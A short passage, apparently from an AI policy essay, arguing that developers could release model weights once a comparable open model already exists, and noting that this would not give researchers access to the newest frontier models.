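A developer could also publish a model's weights once a comparable open model is available elsewhere. This would give rivals and attackers little they didn't already have, while giving researchers another model to study and customers an alternative to Chinese open models. Open models are about three months behind the frontier, so the wait would be short. Waiting this way would not help researchers study the newest and most dangerous models, since only the developers of those models could give them access.
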